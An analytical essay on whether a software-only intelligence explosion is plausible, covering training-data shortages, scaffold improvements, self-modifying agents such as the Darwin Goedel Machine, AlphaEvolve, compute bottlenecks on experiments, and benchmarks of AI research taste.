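No published result appears to show where the gains from generated tasks level off. The Qwen models were well behind the frontier, so their improvement is weak evidence about whether a leading model can gain as much from tasks it wrote itself. An intelligence explosion would also require many rounds, with each improved model writing the tasks for its successor. If the gains shrink quickly from round to round, progress would stall even after a large first gain.

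### Why it may scale badly

Each kind of work tends to need its own environments. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with workflows on which nobody has yet tested a model. Foody runs Mercor and profits from this view, but willdepue also regards coverage of the economy as the main limit on automation. An explosion inside an AI company could begin without environments for most of those occupations, though AI research itself requires many skills. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that these include judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that collecting it would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that such difficulties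 could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

The people who build environments also report a shortage of expertise. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, makes tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" (experts in attacking such systems) to hire, and that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop". Mercor's contractors logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 people working full-time. Mercor's revenue is growing by 70% a year, which would be unlikely if models could already replace these contractors. The company still uses AI heavily. Foody says it spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, though that comparison seems to leave out the contractors.

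Another objection is that people will have taken the easy gains before AI can do this work alone. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly dismisses the idea that better RL environments will push progress above its current trend. A reader replied on its blog that AI systems able to build environments might bootstrap their own improvement. But developers have been buying better environments for some time, so the trend already includes much of that benefit. To raise the trend, AI would have to add far more than the rapidly growing human effort does.

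Willdepue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. If spending grows steadily to that level from $7 billion in 2026, it will nearly double each year and total about $47 billion by the end of 2028. If AI then takes over producing the data, and progress depends on doublings of all past effort, as in the equation for r, the first doubling would require as much useful data as that $47 billion had bought. At $5,000 per task, that is more than nine million tasks. AI systems might write them cheaply, but training on them at $2,400 each would take about $23 billion of compute. A developer with fixed chips would have to get more training value from each task instead of relying on the number of tasks.

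### Davidson's three kinds of shortage

In September 2026 Davidson examined these objections for Forethought. He defines the start of the explosion as the point where a developer would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay that point, because very little data exists on research judgement, although there is plenty on coding. His main argument is about what happens after that point, and it considers quantity, quality and coverage separately.

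Quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has. Davidson doesn't expect a shortage of such data to matter much. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which reduces the need for data as well as compute. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not train on ever larger amounts of data anyway.

Quality is a bigger problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations, and building environments in which models recreate human-written software. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. All these methods draw on existing skill, and the best data they can easily supply is what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, AI systems would have to think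 for a long time to write demonstrations better than any they had seen, or design tasks that lead to better software than anyone has built. Both approaches use scarce compute, but Davidson still thinks AI could exceed the ceiling, partly because experts already set tasks they could not solve themselves but whose solutions they can check.

Coverage means having data on skills that the existing data leaves out. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Adding one paper to the next model's training data would help little, because models need far more examples than people do. Forethought estimates that they need five to six orders of magnitude more tokens. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions.

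Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". A developer could address it by having AI systems write a large and varied body of material on each new technique, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples. It would disappear once models learned about as efficiently as people. AI might eventually be better than people at using new techniques, since thousands of copies could practise one at the same time, while no human would have years of experience with it.

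### Would the delay leave the acceleration intact?

Davidson argues that these problems slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose that without them, an explosion would take 4 months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the data problems, those steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. In the feedback equation, the data problems multiply every doubling time by a constant and leave r unchanged.

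Davidson bases the factor-of-two limit on judgement and has no model that produces it. He would "be surprised" if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. One reason he gives is that data has already been getting close to the human-quality ceiling in many fields, plausibly without slowing software progress. This is weak reassurance, because developers were sharply increasing their spending on experts and environments over the same period. That spending could have kept progress steady even if data were getting harder to improve.

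The arithmetic holds only if the proportional delay stays constant. If it grows by a factor g with each doubling of software, the ratio between successive doubling times becomes

g × 2^(1/r − 1),

and progress accelerates only while g is below 2^(1 − 1/r). The table shows how fast the delay could grow before acceleration stopped. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated effort and fixed experimental compute, p = 0.3.

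| r | Maximum growth in the delay per doubling | With p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 41% | 11% |
| 3 | 59% | 15% |

At Davidson and Houlden's median of r = 1.2, the acceleration has very little margin. For a while, the delay could well grow fast enough to exceed that margin, because human experts would be useful at the start of the explosion but less so as AI pulled ahead. Graders might also become less reliable because nobody outside the system could check them. If r were 3, the acceleration would continue unless the delay worsened severely.

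A fixed delay at each step of AI progress would limit how much progress could speed up. For example, if creating and testing new training material added two months to steps of 4, 1 and 0.25 months, they would take 6, 3 and 2.25 months. The total would more than double, from 5.25 months to 11.25, and no later step could take less than two months. This is a pessimistic case, since better AI would write the material faster and better software would shorten the training. But any part of the delay that didn't shrink would eventually limit the pace of progress.

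A more optimistic possibility is that data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches human quality, so the slowdown is already part of the historical trend. The difficulty would then stop rising past that ceiling, and r would be higher than past data suggest. Davidson considers this but leans towards a single drop at the ceiling, because extracting human skill and creating something better are different activities.

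That difference also weakens his conclusion. Estimates of r for language models come from a period when researchers could improve data by selecting and buying what people had already produced. Better selection alone accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish when AI has to create the better data itself. Davidson assumes that each step would be harder but that r would stay the same. However, r could just as easily be lower, since this activity has no track record.

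## Do scaffold improvements compound or pay off once?

Scaffolds are the easiest part of an AI system for another AI to improve. New training data helps only after a training run, but a scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent can rewrite it and test the new version the same day. If each better scaffold also made the agent better at designing the next one, progress could speed up without any training. But if good ideas soon run out, or new models perform just as well without scaffolds, scaffolds will provide little beyond a one-time boost.

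### What a scaffold adds

The simplest scaffold for an agent is a loop known as ReAct. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes. Designers add to this loop in several ways:

- Tools let the model search files, or edit one line without rewriting the whole file.
- Memory keeps notes from earlier steps and shortens them when they become too long for the model to read.
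- Planning makes the model write and update a to-do list.
- Retries and voting have the model attempt a task several times and submit the most common answer, or the one a second model rates highest.
- Several copies of the model can divide the work, with one writing code and another testing it.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these parts separately. It started with mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop that only runs commands, and had Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max write whole programs to match the behaviour of existing ones. The bare loop scored 42.9%. Adding file tools raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding extra copies of the model with jobs designed for this task raised it by 5.9. Shortening the memory lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two best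 parts, while the model read 16% more tokens and wrote 38% more.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

A five-point gain on one test may mean more than a ten-point gain on another, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts gains from scaffolds into equivalent increases in training compute. A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to reach the same score without the scaffold. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given a scaffold matches a bare model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the scaffold is worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

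They calculated this from other researchers' published results. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and many more than twentyfold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on suitable tests | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to think step by step | over 9× | 10× |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | over 26× | 5–50× |
| An agent with memory that gives subtasks to copies of itself | over 10× | about 80× |
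| A second model choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26× | 200× |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× | 1× |

These figures are for models available by 2023, on tasks that suited each technique. They cannot simply be multiplied together, because Davidson and colleagues did not know how much the techniques could improve performance when combined. Several of the techniques also need extra inference compute, so the same chips can do fewer tasks.

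Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for current models, but scores from later studies allow a rough substitute, which is to measure how long developers took to get the same improvement from a new model. In leaderboard results collected by Hu and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The better scaffold therefore raised the score about as much as three months of progress in models did.

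### The case for a one-off gain

OpenHands added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to the newer Claude 4 Sonnet's. The newer model had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the drop, because OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of its failures (16%, compared with 29% for the older model). In Hu and colleagues' own tests on harder bugs, OpenCode, a commercial-grade scaffold, beat the bare loop by 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scaffolds scored almost the same, at 34.3% and 33.7%.

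Newer models score higher even in an old scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The best of the more elaborate scaffolds in its comparison reached 77.6% with an Opus model of the same generation. The older GPT-4o, by contrast, scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold.

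One reason is that developers train new models to do what a scaffold used to make them do. Step-by-step prompting was once worth a ninefold increase in training compute, but reasoning models since o1 have worked through problems step by step without being prompted to. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have also trained recent models heavily on bug fixing, so the models need less guidance.

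METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct, one of METR's scaffolds, in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. However, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the practical improvement in late 2025. The two could both be right, since people usually use these products interactively and METR's agents worked alone. Performance without human help matters more for an intelligence explosion.

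Other differences between scaffolds mainly affect how much compute they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Replacing a wasteful scaffold could free a lot of compute for more AI researchers, but a developer can eliminate the same waste only once.

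If successive redesigns multiply performance by 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, the total gain is about 2x, and further redesigns add little. If every redesign multiplied performance by 1.5, ten of them would multiply it by about 58. The bug-fixing results look more like the first pattern.

### Where stronger models gain more

The pattern can reverse on longer, less structured tasks. When Hu and colleagues had models write whole programs, only the newest consistently did better in OpenCode than in the bare loop. They argue that a scaffold makes up for a model's weaknesses on simple repairs, but that on open-ended work a model must be quite capable to use a complex scaffold at all.

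Weak models can fail in such scaffolds for trivial reasons. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the small model Seed-Coder-8B made 1,000 attempts at bug-fixing tasks in OpenHands and 1,000 in another scaffold, and every one ended in an error. *DAR* (2026) found that a scaffold that helped frontier models with legal and policy rules made weaker open models worse. On one set of tax calculations, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six scaffolds in which one lightweight model's score varied by up to 44 points. Such large differences do not always mean that the better scaffold adds much, because the model may be failing in the worse one.

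*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that require web searches and file reading. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. At the harder of two levels, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from a better scaffold. Its scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points, or 14 if attempts affected by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. However, the ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, and Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made a separate planning step more helpful. The result is good evidence that stronger models don't always depend less on their scaffold, but weak evidence that scaffolds generally help stronger models more.

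The tasks that matter for a software-only explosion are those of AI research. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested combinations of models and scaffolds on research work, and the best was Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop, with a success rate of 68.3%. A stronger model raised the success rate by 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 in Claude Code. If strong models do research best with few restrictions, elaborate scaffolds may have little left to add. Matching scaffolds to tasks could still help, since *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when its overall score stays the same.

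### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead. The system started with one agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and a crude file editor. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read its own test logs, proposed a feature, and added it to its code.

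The system tried each new agent on 10 bug-fixing tasks, on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on another 140 if it was among the best. The archive kept mediocre agents too, because some later led to good ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools to their own code, along with a routine that uses more inference compute to make several attempts and choose the best.

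Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This is the most direct evidence for compounding, because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. But the experiment covers only 80 rounds, and one run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving.

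The final scaffold also helped models that the search had not used. It raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19% to 59.5%. But mini-SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold that only runs commands, scores 52.8% with the same Claude model. That figure comes from a larger set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of Claude's 40-point gain came from fixing a poor starting scaffold.

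The agents could not change their model's weights or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. Later systems relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how promising its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) covers Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

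### Automatic scaffold search in 2026

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used one agent to improve scaffolds for other models. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, could read the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold it had already tried, and it used them to work out why earlier attempts had failed. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. On a text classification task, the best scaffold scored 56.7% when the agent could read the logs and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores.

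| Final test | Human-designed method | Scaffold found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% |

The mathematics scaffold looks up similar solved problems. This raised scores by 4.7 points compared with no lookup, but a standard keyword search achieved most of that gain. The search that found the scaffold used only one of the five models, so the improvement transferred to the others. TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long command-line tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for both the scaffold search and the final test. They checked for signs that the scaffolds had memorised particular tasks, but some of the gain may still be specific to that benchmark.

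Overfitting is a common problem. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work that found limited gains on new tasks and warned that overlap between search and test tasks can exaggerate the gains. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tries to prevent overfitting by restricting which parts of the scaffold the searching agent may edit. Transfer to other models varies by method. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Opus 4.6 designed scaffolds that the weaker Haiku 4.5 used on assistant tasks. Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 30.2% with one from Meta-Harness and 35.6% with one from AutoSaddler.

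Search can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) improved the scaffold around a DeepSeek model so that it solved at least 14 of 18 command-line tasks, up from 10, with 56% fewer tokens per task. That saving would let the same chips do more than twice as many tasks, which counts as an increase in the level of software. But the gains were measured on the same 18 tasks used in the search, and each further halving of token use has to come from a scaffold that is already leaner.

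### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scaffold that has sped up the training of the models it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system uses promising versions as starting points for new proposals. Google applied it to a kernel (a low-level program that runs on the chip) used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

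The feedback loop exists, but the gain is small. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress, and doubling training efficiency would take about 69 separate savings of that size. The figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so eliminating its running time entirely would have saved no more than that. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The saving in labour may matter more, since kernel work that took experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

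Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company regularly used the system to optimise the design of its AI chips. The system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's, which would leave more room for improvement. Google DeepMind expected AlphaEvolve to improve as the company's language models improved. But the 2026 update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so there is no public evidence that the gains to Google DeepMind's own models are growing.

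### Training the next model on scaffolded work

Scaffolds could also compound through training. Suppose a bare model solves 40% of a set of tasks, and a scaffold that lets it test its work and try again raises this to 60%. The developer trains the next model on the successful attempts until it solves 60% without help. A new scaffold then raises that model to 75%, and the cycle repeats. If scaffolds are considered alone, the tendency of new models to absorb what a scaffold did suggests a one-off gain, but in this cycle it lets each new scaffold build on the gains from the last. Training on the successful attempts also saves inference compute, because the developer runs the repeated attempts when making the training data and not on every later task.

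Parts of this cycle are already in use. Davidson and colleagues describe a model that wrote coding puzzles and solutions, which a program checked. Fine-tuning the model on the correct ones used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each model helps generate training data for the next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) combines scaffold search with training of the model. However, the agent that runs the search can see correct fixes for the practice tasks, so the method doesn't rely entirely on what the AI can discover for itself.

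The gap between a bare model and a scaffolded one may close after a few rounds of scaffolding and training. Retries and voting work because a model can solve some problems that it usually gets wrong on the first attempt. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics often reduces the gain from these methods, which leaves less for the next round to add. On their planning task, though, training enabled the model to solve new problems. The cycle could also continue if stronger models can use tools or divisions of labour that would confuse weaker ones, as Hu and colleagues' results on whole programs suggest. No published experiment appears to have followed a frontier model through several rounds.

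### A test of the two views

With a better base model, the same amount of search should produce a larger gain if scaffold improvements compound, and a smaller one if their benefits are mostly one-time. Compute is the natural measure of search effort because a software-only explosion assumes fixed hardware. To test which is true, a developer could give an older and a newer model the same compute to improve the same scaffold, measure both results on new tasks, and convert each gain into an equivalent increase in training compute.

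The evidence on whether scaffold improvements compound is weak and mixed. Search has become faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to produce 80 agents in 2025, while Meta-Harness tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours in 2026, though the two projects used different tasks and amounts of compute. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only when coding agents improved around the start of 2026. But the stronger model gained less from search on TerminalBench-2, where Opus 4.6 improved by 1.7 points and Haiku 4.5 by 3.9. Lee and colleagues also used only one searching agent, so their results cannot show whether a better one would find larger gains. Scaffolds could help drive an acceleration if newer models gain more from the same search compute, but otherwise each generation will get a boost no larger than the last.

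## Would a shortage of experiments stop the acceleration?

Researchers have to test a new training recipe, data filter or scaffold before they know whether it works, and the tests run on chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed. Past some point, the researchers might have far more good ideas than the developer could test, and adding more researchers would achieve little.

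Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the reasoning of the five researchers whose estimates Davidson and Houlden considered, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They guessed that the speed-up would be 2- to 20-fold, but they assumed that compute would keep growing at its usual pace, so their figures for a fixed stock of chips would presumably have been lower.

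### A ceiling on research effort

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more compute per worker. A standard formula combines experimental compute K and research labour L, here with equal weights, into research effort F:

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

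Suppose that K, L and F all start at 1 and only labour grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so F cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). That ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 2/3. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 5/6 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
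| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | No limit |

A ceiling on research effort would eventually end the acceleration even if r, the returns to software research, were high. Each doubling of software takes more work than the last, so once effort stops growing, each doubling also takes longer. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find, in which case even a constant human workforce would set off an explosion.

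With σ above 1, the threshold for an explosion is still r = 1. At σ = 1, the threshold is 1 divided by labour's weight, so r has to exceed 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and 3 if labour's weight is a third. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 spending that compute's weight is about two thirds, which would raise the threshold to about 3, above all their central estimates of r. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller allowance for fixed experimental compute when they reduced r from 4 to 3.

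### What company budgets show

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives the estimate of σ.

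The first estimate used raw compute and gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second used the number of frontier-sized experiments that the compute could pay for, and gave σ = −0.10. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

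Both results come from the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they were buying raw compute, they were shifting their spending to an input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. If they were buying frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

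The data cannot show which description is right. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The frontier version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect it is meant to measure. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. An error in the ratio could distort the result only if the true ratio changed over time.

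The raw-compute result is also less firm than its standard error suggests. With a different measure of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89. That is below 1, but the ceiling it implies, about 300-fold, might never matter in practice. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. More seriously, no company in the sample added much labour while its compute stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

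### Ways around the shortage

Economists have much better data on other industries. One estimate for American factories puts σ at 0.7, which with equal weights would limit the speed-up to about fivefold. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research, because they come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of σ, but it isn't evidence that σ is high.

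AI researchers could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and point out that, if it stays constant, it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. To relieve the shortage for long, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests to large runs. Some methods fail in small tests but succeed in large ones. One researcher interviewed for Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. The benefits of much past software progress also seem to have grown with scale, so a developer that relied on small tests could miss some of the most valuable ideas.

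Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the number of experiments doubles along with the number of researchers. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to r = 1. Davidson thinks this removes the basis of the objection, which depends on experiments being a fixed input.

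A sceptic can reply that researchers need to test ideas on something close to the best current model. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute of a frontier run still uses 1% after the software improves, because the developer uses the improvement to train a better frontier model. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But the growth of those runs may itself have produced many of the algorithmic gains. More recent history also fits the sceptic's view. For about two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs grew little while the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Developers could therefore run more near-frontier experiments than before, and progress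 sped up, though the spread of RL could also explain the acceleration.

Some improvements need no large experiments. Davidson points to scaffolds and models that generate their own training data, and argues that AI researchers would concentrate on whichever approach depended least on compute. This works only while that approach keeps producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which nobody can improve by more than a factor of two. If the gains from scaffolds are mostly one-time, researchers will use them up and return to work that needs experiments.

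Finally, AI systems might be better researchers than humans as well as more numerous, and the factory estimates don't measure the effect of better researchers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. But one of Forethought's interviewees thought that noisy results limit how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many people are already good at it.

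Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that unlimited brilliant labour would speed up software progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. He accepts that a sceptic could deny this. He says the exact value within his range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table above, it matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold at σ = 1 but only 10-fold at σ = 5/6.

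Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho later put the chance of a gain of the same size at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range, so the two disagree more about the reasons than about the outcome.

### The time that training takes

Even a successful experiment may not help straight away, because many improvements take effect only when the developer trains a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months. Davidson assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises the number to six, because the developer uses one doubling to shorten the training run by half instead of to make the model more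 capable.

With Davidson and Houlden's later median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, software would have to double about 20 times before its pace of progress doubled, so one extra doubling would make little difference. Retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios.

The length of training runs matters more if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened them. Davidson modelled an explosion that would reach its mathematical limit in five months if every improvement took effect at once. Reaching that limit took 16 months when the first training run lasted 100 days, and 10 months when it lasted 30 days.

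Training runs of about a month are already realistic. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, 200,000 H100 chips would take a little over three weeks to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models required. Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training or a better scaffold without retraining it from scratch. However, if an agent takes several hours to attempt a task during RL, adding chips lets the developer run more attempts at once but does not make each attempt finish sooner.

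### Is post-training research cheaper to test?

The shortage of experiments would be less serious if researchers could judge post-training ideas on small models or in short runs. One interviewee told Forethought that fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute, so abundant AI researchers could produce many more specialised models. But the interviews took place in March 2024, before the large expansion of reinforcement learning.

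A general RL recipe is fairly easy to test on a small scale, as Khatri and colleagues did, but short tests can mislead. In their experiments, larger batches raised the performance ceiling, but a researcher who looked only at early scores would have rejected them.

New RL environments are harder to test on small models, because a small model will fail every attempt at a task difficult enough to teach a frontier model something. The researcher then learns only that the task is hard. The natural test is a short run on the frontier model itself. Under Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's assumptions, one run costs $480 of compute per task, so a trial of 1,000 tasks would cost about $480,000, compared with $2 million for a pretraining experiment at 1% of the size of a $200 million run.

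Post-training trials of this kind are therefore cheaper, but relying on them would probably only delay the shortage of experiments. OpenAI's research compute in 2025, about $9 billion, would have paid for roughly 50 such trials a day if the company had spent it on nothing else. That is plenty for a human research staff, but a workforce hundreds of times larger would soon have to wait to run its experiments.

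### Can AI choose better experiments?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment on a single H100 chip. The Researcher gets 40 hours of chip time, and experiments run one at a time.

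The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar, unused task. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as accurately as possible.

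For comparison, they recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same chip time, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
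|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, and its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among the leading models, this efficiency multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The later rate is equivalent to a 16-fold increase per year, much faster than the growth in the supply of chips.

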